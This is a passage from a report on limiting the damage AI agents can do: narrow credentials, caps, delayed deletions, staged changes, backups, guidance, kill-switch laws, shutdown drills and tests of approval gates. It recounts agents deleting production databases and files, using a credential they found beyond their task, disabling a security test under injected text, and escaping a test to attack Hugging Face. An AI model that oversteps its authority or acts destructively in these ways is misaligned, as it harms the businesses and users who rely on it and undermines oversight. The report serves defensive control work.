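| Draft or staged change | The system that holds the real version | Changes that nobody has accepted | Somebody has to review the result | A bad draft that somebody accepts |
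| Protected backup | An account that the agent cannot enter | Permanent loss of data | Storage, tests and time to restore | The outage, and work since the last copy |

### Authority that excludes deletion

The PocketOS deletion shows how hard it can be to give an agent narrow authority. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Crane explains that the agent deleted the volume with a token the company had created to add and remove web domains. The agent was working in a test environment and wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only that environment.

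Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that Railway's token page did not make this option obvious. Both can be right, because a token limited to the test environment should have prevented the loss, but a token for managing the live product's domains needs access to the live environment, where it could still have deleted the volume unless Railway separated the two permissions.

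Other providers combine permissions too. According to Akamai's *Delete a volume*, the general permission to read and write volumes also allows deleting them, and nobody can undo the deletion. A company can work around this by running its own small service that holds the provider's credential and passes on every request except deletions. This fails if the agent can find the credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did.

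A rule that lets an agent delete only what it created depends on an accurate record of what it created. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes an evening in February 2026 when Claude Code was supposed to remove some duplicate cloud resources. It used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of what it manages. The agent had unpacked an older list, which covered the live platform of an online school, DataTalks.Club. When it told Terraform to destroy everything on the list, the school lost its database and two and a half years of students' work. A rule based on the agent's own list would have allowed this. The provider's record of who created each resource would have been a safer basis.

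AWS, the school's cloud provider, also offers deletion protection, a setting that blocks the deletion of a database. alexeyondata turned it on afterwards but points out that a command can turn it off again, so it is a firm limit only if the agent's credential cannot change the setting.

An agent that is fully blocked from deleting files can still do a lot of harm. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 39% involved deletion, while 44% involved writing, such as replacing real content with invented data. An agent that edits files needs permission to write to them, so operators need staged changes or backups, rather than a ban, to limit this harm.

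### Caps on number and value

A cap limits how many actions go through in a given period, or how much money they move. Parakhin's operation limit applies to each credential, but a cap in the payment system can cover all the company's payments, no matter which copy of the agent sends them.

The payment agent sends 108 small payments an hour, and they add up, so limiting the size of each payment isn't enough. Surapani and colleagues call limits on the combined effect of permitted actions "aggregation bounds" and count them among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

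What the cap counts can matter more than how low it is. In the fraud example, the agent keeps to its usual 120 payments an hour, so a cap of 150 per hour would never take effect, but all the money goes to one account. If the payment system allowed only five payments a day to any one account before requiring a check by the accounts department, the fraud would end with the fifth payment, at 10:02. The company would also need a cap on value, in case those five payments were large.

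A thief with 30 accounts could still collect 150 payments under this rule, as many as in the original worst case. The rule would also hold up payments to an honest supplier that sends ten invoices a day, until somebody raised the supplier's limit.

Like Parakhin's limit, a cap does little against a single ruinous action. The PocketOS deletion took one request, as Jacobs also reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, so even a cap of one deletion a day would have allowed it.

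### A delay before the effect becomes final

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's main remedy was to extend the dashboard's 48-hour delay to its API, a change it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). An API request now schedules the deletion, and Railway emails the customer's administrators a link to cancel it. Abdelwahab published simplified code showing that the timer is part of Railway's own system, so it does not depend on the agent's harness.

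This would have saved PocketOS's data. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which would have left almost two days to cancel it.

The delay has to cover every route to the action. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a database volume in the same way. A Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard, so Railway's staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS agent used it.

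A delayed deletion can still cause an outage. According to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the volume is effectively frozen during the 48-hour delay, so a business that depends on it has to wait until an administrator cancels the deletion.

The delay can also confuse people. meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, reported a fault because deleted volumes kept appearing in the list, and repeated the deletion several times before learning that it had worked. An agent might make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete. The system should therefore reply that the deletion is scheduled and give the scheduled time.

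### The payment agent with a 30-minute hold

Suppose the bank now holds each of the company's payments for 30 minutes, and the company cancels everything still on hold at the moment the agent's access ends. The number of payments that get away is

payments released = 2 per minute × (total delay − 30 minutes)

or zero if the total delay is shorter than the hold. The table applies this to the delays from the earlier examples, including the fraud that nobody notices for a day.

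| Total delay | Payments submitted | Cancelled in time | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 min | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 45 min | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 75 min | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 1,505 min (about 25 hours) | 3,010 | 60 | 2,950 |

The hold never contains more than 60 payments, so it can save at most 60. It saves all the payments if the company responds in 16 minutes, but only 2% of them if nobody notices for a day. Unlike a cap, a hold still needs somebody to act, though it gives them more time.

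It also changes that person's first step, which should be to cancel the held payments. In the 75-minute case, the manager gives the order at 10:15, when every fraudulent payment is still on hold. If someone cancels those payments at once and keeps cancelling new ones as they arrive, no money leaves the company, even though the agent's token works until 11:15. This person again needs bank access separate from the agent's.

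The right length depends on when people are watching. Thirty minutes is enough for a company that responds in 16 minutes, but not for one whose staff go home at six. Payments made overnight would have to wait until somebody checked them in the morning. Even Railway's 48-hour window can be too short. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopened.

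### When the reviewer fails as well

The hold and the approval gate can both fail on the same day. In the 75-minute case, the hold leaves 45 minutes of payments unprotected. Nine of those 90 payments are large enough to need approval. This example assumes that every payment in the period is faulty.

The example uses two catch rates for the reviewer, both from Anthropic's test of dangerous coding commands. Human testers caught 13.6%, and the automated reviewer caught 89%. The second rate stands in for that of a very attentive person. Nobody has shown that either rate applies to payments, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

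| | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments released (of 9) | About 8 | About 1 |
| Small payments released | 81 | 81 |
| Loss at $18,000 per large and $200 per small payment | About $160,000 | About $34,000 |

As before, an attentive reviewer reduces the number of faulty payments only slightly, from about 89 to 82, but reduces the loss by almost four-fifths. With a total delay of 16 minutes, the loss would be zero in both columns because the company would cancel every payment before it was released.

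The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats approval and stopping as separate. A reviewer who refuses a payment because the account looks wrong has also detected the fraud. Six large payments arrive in the first half-hour. If the reviewer had an independent 13.6% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one would be 58%. This would help only if the refusal led somebody to check the other payments, so a refusal for suspected fraud should pause the agent automatically. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer who never compares account numbers will miss all six.

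### Drafts and staged changes

A payment on hold goes out unless somebody objects, but a draft has no effect until somebody accepts it. Drafts are therefore safer when nobody is paying attention, though they delay the work.

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent fixing a bug in a company's private code. The agent can propose a change, but the repository blocks it from merging the change into the product. If hostile text in the code leads the agent to switch off a security test, the agent wastes some time, but the product stays the same until a person accepts the proposal.

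Staging has to happen where the agent cannot bypass it. Railway had staged changes, which let customers compare the old and new versions before changes take effect, but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the programming interface. Claude Code's undo function has a similar gap. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that the function covers edits the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not files it deletes, moves or copies with shell commands.

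YoloFS avoids this by staging changes in the file system itself, whichever command makes them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the changes were still only staged, so the user could reject them. A system like this could have held back the deletion of the 48,218 files if it had covered the live folders, although YoloFS itself runs on Linux and the developer was using Windows.

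Accepting a draft is an approval, and people can do it as hastily as any other review. Someone who accepts 500 changed files with one click has gained little from the staging, although staging does let them review the changes when they have time. Holding a payment as a draft until a person accepts it is just an approval gate.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

Backups are the last protection for data, but in all three incidents the first copies people looked for were lost too. The developer in September had kept the file history on the same computer, with no remote copy, and the agent destroyed it. At DataTalks.Club, the automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Crane found that Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

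Two of the three were lucky enough to get their data back through their providers. AWS found a snapshot of the school's database that its customer could not see, and restored it after 24 hours. Tom's Hardware confirms that Railway, which also keeps offsite backups for disasters, recovered PocketOS's data. By then Crane had spent a day helping car rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. A backup that only the provider can restore may save the data but still leave the business waiting a day or more.

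Of the reports with known outcomes in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% involved an unrecoverable loss, either total or partial, and another 29% took substantial effort to fix.

After the deletion, alexeyondata set up backup copies that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program also restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. This takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the restored copy can then be used in an emergency. The test is useful because a company can't be sure its backups work if it has never restored one.

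An agent with broad access to the same cloud account could still use a different command to delete backups kept outside Terraform. The backups should be in a separate account, under credentials that the agent's machine does not hold.

Even then, a restored backup is out of date. A copy made at 2 a.m. is 21 hours old by 11 p.m., about when the school lost its database. A company can make copies more often, but it has to pay to store them. Restoring a backup also can't reverse a completed payment or take back an email that someone has read.

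### Disclosure

Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations in the study of coding agents, and no backup can undo a leak. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, which makes the leaked copy useless, but a company can't change its customers' medical histories.

The useful limits therefore apply before the data leaves. The company can give the agent fewer records to read and cap how many it can fetch in an hour, which reduces the size of a leak. It can also hold outgoing emails for half an hour, as it does payments. OpenAI recommends restricting the destinations an agent can reach and reviewing its abilities in combination. Reading sensitive data and sending messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they let the agent disclose what it reads. Giving these abilities to separate agents helps only if the agent that reads the records cannot pass them to the one that sends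 messages.

These limits make the agent less useful. An agent that answers customers has to read their records and send them replies, so a company can at most restrict it to the record of the customer it is answering.

### Whether the limits cost too much speed

Companies buy agents largely for their speed. A 30-minute hold delays each payment without reducing how many the agent can make. An agent that pays 120 invoices an hour still pays 120 an hour, and a supplier who expects the money within 30 days will not notice the delay. Having people check each invoice for five minutes would take ten reviewers. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) similarly notes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck in coding once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Limits that need no reviewer can therefore make an agent faster overall, if they let the company remove some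 of its approval requests.

The objection is much stronger when an action's value depends on doing it immediately. An agent that trades shares or blocks a cyberattack cannot wait half an hour. Caps and narrow authority are still possible in such cases, but they may not be enough. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) accept that monitoring costs may make people cheaper than agents for some high-consequence work.

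They also recommend stricter controls for irreversible tasks, such as a trade or a deletion, than for drafting an email. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This adds little delay for most agents, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. For the payment agent, whose actions are all hard to reverse, the company could exempt small payments to accounts it has paid for years and hold the rest.

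Badly chosen limits can also make things less safe. OpenAI warns that when controls get in the way of legitimate work, people turn to tools with less oversight. It suggests telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also suggests giving an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates that its limits work.

After nearly losing everything, the owner of the DataTalks.Club platform chose the slowest option, where agents no longer run any Terraform commands and a person reviews and carries out every plan. This is understandable, but it makes safety depend on that person's attention again. With a credential that could not delete the database or reach the backups, the agent could have kept building new systems at full speed.

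## What guidance and law ask organisations to have and to test

The main guidance contains few numbers for how quickly an organisation must be able to stop an agent, or how many bad requests its reviewers should catch. Under most of it, organisations should have both controls but set the standard themselves. The American bills that have attracted the most attention concern shutting down an AI model, a different task that falls mainly to the company running the model.

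### What the guidance asks for

OpenAI's enterprise guide and AWS's advice on agents come from companies that sell the technology. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, published interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October, according to The Business Times's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

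| Guidance | Stopping and revoking | Time limit for revocation | Approval | Measure of approval quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stop the work, revoke the authority and verify both | None | Independent check before sending funds, changing records or contacting customers | None |
| AWS, two practices on approval | Make saved approvals revocable | None | Stricter approval for riskier actions | Look for signs of fatigue, with no threshold |
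| NCSC | Halt the agent, and be able to cut its network and model connections | "Immediately" | Human oversight of higher-risk uses | None in press accounts |
| MAS guidelines | Limit, suspend or replace an outside AI service that is too risky | None in press accounts | Human oversight in proportion to risk | None in press accounts |

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Revoking the agent's credentials often isn't enough, because a cancelled credential may work for several more minutes at a large cloud provider. The NCSC therefore also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. Without the model, the agent cannot work out its next step, but payments the bank has already accepted will still go out.

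OpenAI's more detailed guide says that when an agent is compromised, the organisation should stop issuing credentials to it, end its tasks and sessions, and notify the other systems it uses. Responders should then verify that earlier credentials and delegated work are contained. For each agent in production, the organisation should record who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent restarts. The guide sets no time limits for any of this. OpenAI could have asked each organisation to set its own, which would need to vary by agent because a minute's delay matters much more for an agent that sends payments than for one that drafts reports.

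AWS gives the most specific guidance on approval. It recommends logging each reviewer's identity, their decision, and the times of the notification and response, then checking the records periodically for signs of fatigue. If nobody responds within a time limit set by the organisation, the request should go to another reviewer or the system should block the action.

AWS also wants fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide which actions a person must review. Hostile text could cause a model to classify a dangerous action as low-risk, so no reviewer would see it. A model may still suggest a classification, provided that fixed rules check it.

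The AWS practice described above recommends a reviewer even for low-risk changes to data. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* instead lets low-risk, reversible actions proceed autonomously and medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is kept informed. Only high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The evidence on approval fatigue favours this tiered approach. AGENTREL02-BP05 also recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which could show that reviewers are under pressure before they start to miss problems.

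IMDA, the Singaporean agency that asks for human approval of irreversible actions, comes closer to requiring a test. It recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective, partly because of automation bias. An audit could involve planting faults or just confirming that an approval screen exists, but only planting faults would show whether the reviewer notices them.

Turner reports that the NCSC also warns that an agent may lose important constraints when its harness compresses a long conversation, as Summer Yue's agent did. Repeating the constraints may help, but the NCSC advises against relying on instructions alone. It suggests running agents only during office hours until the controls have proved effective. Earlier joint guidance from several cyber agencies, summarised in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, recommends keeping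 human approval for high-impact actions.

### Singapore's timetable for banks

MAS's guidelines cover every kind of AI at all the financial institutions it supervises. They take effect in two phases. The first, from 7 October 2027, covers governance, a list of the AI in use and the ability to assess its risks. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* places testing, monitoring and strict human control in the second phase, from 8 October 2028, while The Business Times gives the date as 7 October. Singapore's banks therefore have almost two years before MAS expects them to meet this part of the guidelines.

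According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, the 2025 consultation draft said that human oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and that institutions should document interventions. A bank could not easily meet the expectation about bias and fatigue with a log of approvals alone.

MAS and a group of financial and technology companies also published a framework specifically for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), on 3 July. It covers what an agent may do, how to assess each proposed action before it runs and which records to keep. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that actions are checked before they run because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. But Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI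 safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

### Laws and bills

The table gives the latest reported status of the American measures. Its sources are Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) for the House bill, News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) for the Senate bill, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) for the planned bill on agents, and an opinion article in Gulf News for California.

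| Measure | Latest reported status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | In committee on 26 November 2026 | Make large developers able to shut down a model or suspend an account |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | One senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September | Make developers build a kill switch into advanced models |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (House) | Announced on 9 September but not introduced by 16 September | Produce federal guidelines for tracking and controlling agents |
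| California's executive order | Issued by the governor | Ask experts for recommendations, including on emergency shutoffs |

None of these currently requires an ordinary company to stop its own agents within a set time. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant, because its guidelines would cover how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

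The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would impose a different kind of duty, to be able to shut down a model. It would apply to any company that offers others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop the system running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

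Suspending an account comes closest to stopping one deployed agent. If the model's provider suspended the invented payment company's account, the payment agent could not plan any more payments. But the payment system would still accept the agent's token, and the bank would still send any payments it had on hold. Shutting down the whole model would leave the same gaps and also stop every other customer's agents, including any that pay salaries. The bill tells the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving to an earlier version, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

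The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for carrying out an emergency shutdown order. The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had obeyed, and the department would then check through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This check is useful because the company's confirmation could be misleading, just as a screen can show a task as cancelled while it is still running. An appeal would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

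Most agent failures would probably be too small to trigger an order. The bill covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. If every large payment were $18,000 and every small one $200, the payment agent would have to misdirect every payment, around the clock, for more than 17 days to reach that sum. The bill also covers loss of control, with no minimum damage, when a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This could include quite small incidents, depending on how the department interpreted it.

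It is less clear whether the bill would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to others, whereas the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines one form of testing as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument would not settle whether the bill applies to an unreleased model.

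The Senate bill's sponsor, John Kennedy, would let the companies decide whether to press the switch. Rand Paul, who blocked the fast-track vote, objected that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds largely avoid this problem, but they also exclude most organisations that use agents.

In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, security executive Jason Rebholz says a universal switch is nearly impossible to build and advises companies to control their own agents. Gulf News adds that a provider can control its own service, but not copies of a model that others run. If the payment company ran an openly available model on its own servers, an order to the developer would not stop the agent. A national shutdown law might still help against a dangerous model, but companies would also need their own means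 of stopping an agent.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns individual systems in use, so it relates more closely to the two controls than the American bills do. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article sets neither a maximum stopping time nor a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

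The law classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, so an agent that takes high-impact actions may not qualify. An agent that decides who gets a loan would normally be high-risk, but one that pays supplier invoices probably would not, even though its payments are hard to reverse.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date when its rules for most high-risk systems would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should confirm which date governs its system before treating Article 14 as a current duty.

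### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends giving agents no access to an organisation's systems until they pass a stand-down drill. In the drill, the organisation orders its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and testing them one at a time could not have shown what they would do together.

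Since the guidance gives no deadline, the organisation has to set a pass mark. It can start from the number of harmful actions it could tolerate. If no work is in flight,

longest acceptable revocation latency = tolerable actions ÷ rate of action − detection − decision

Suppose the payment company could bear 40 misdirected payments. At two a minute, that allows a total delay of 20 minutes. Detection and decision took 15 minutes in the earlier example, so revocation must take no more than five. A revocation notice that reaches every system within a minute would meet that limit, but one that took 15 minutes, the longest delay Microsoft warns of, would allow 60 misdirected payments.

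The company could run the drill with the payment agent, a sub-agent that looks up bank details, and another agent that updates the accounts.

1. **Prepare harmless work.** The agents send $1 payments between the company's own accounts. When the order comes, one payment should be waiting in a queue, another on a timer and a third on hold at the bank.
2. **Give the order.** The person on call uses the normal procedure while an observer records the time.
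3. **Try the old credentials.** A separate program tries every credential the agents held, including those of the sub-agent. It keeps trying for several minutes after the first refusal, as the researchers did with Google's deleted keys.
4. **Watch the receiving systems.** The bank's records show when the last payment went out. The observer watches for longer than the longest hold or timer.
5. **Restart.** Staff compare the company's records with the bank's and check that no agent pays anything twice.

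The drill should test both whether the agents stop when told to and whether the systems they use reject their revoked credentials. An agent that stops in a drill may not stop in the middle of a hard task, but a payment system that rejects its credential will do so whatever the agent is doing.

If the company relies on expiring tokens, the observer should give the order just after the agent has renewed its token, so that the drill tests the worst case. One pass is weak evidence, because an arrangement that fails half the time has an even chance of passing one drill and a one-in-eight chance of passing three in a row.

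A drill that starts with the order to stop an agent leaves out detecting the problem and deciding to act, which took far longer than the technical steps at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI recommends that organisations rehearse their response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data before they give agents broad autonomy. An unannounced drill also tests whether on-call staff notice the problem and whether anyone feels entitled to stop the agent. At least one unannounced drill should take place at night or over a weekend, after the company has passed one during office hours.

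Drills delay legitimate payments and can do harm if a system fails to restart properly. A company can begin with a test copy of its systems, but the copy may lack the outside suppliers and forgotten credentials that cause problems in a real stop.

The experiments by Deochake and by Liu and colleagues cover parts of a drill, but they tested software under controlled conditions and provide little evidence about whether a company's staff would find the right switch in time.

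### Tests of approval

The main test of an approval gate is to plant faults and measure the share that reviewers stop. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is a good reason to run this test. The organisation should also count the legitimate requests that reviewers refuse. Logs of ordinary work can supply further measures.

| Measure | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults caught | Whether reviewers notice harmful requests | The planted faults may be easier than real ones |
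| Share of legitimate requests refused | How much useful work the gate blocks | Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable caution |
| Time with the request open | Whether the reviewer could have read it | The reviewer may have been doing something else |
| Decisions changed | Whether review affects what the agent does | Few changes may mean few faults or little attention |

The log has to record when the reviewer opened the request. AWS recommends recording when the system sent the notification and when the reviewer answered, but the interval between them includes time in the queue. If a payment request waited eight minutes and the reviewer then looked at it for two seconds, the log would show an interval of about eight minutes, which could be mistaken for a careful review.

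Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of where review catches serious problems, where it changes what an agent does, and where it only adds delay. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan works for a technology supplier, and the figure comes from a single kind of work, but the cost gives companies a reason to measure what the oversight achieves.

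The payment reviewer sees 12 requests an hour, or 1,920 in a month of 20 eight-hour days. At four minutes each, they take 128 hours. If the reviewer changed six decisions in the month, the review time comes to about 21 hours per change. Whether that time was well spent depends on whether the changes stopped $18,000 frauds or corrected spelling, so the log needs to include what changed and why.

A low number of changes is not enough reason to remove the gate. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if it seldom changes anything. It may also protect against a rare but ruinous payment that did not occur that month.

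The company can test approval and stopping together by planting a request with altered bank details. If the reviewer refuses it, the observer measures how long somebody takes to pause the agent and check its other payments. The company still fails the test if the reviewer refuses one fraudulent payment while the agent sends 30 more.

If the result is poor, the company should first reduce the number of requests or improve the information they show. If reviewers with enough time and information still miss most planted faults, the company should stop counting their approval as protection and put a limit in the payment system.
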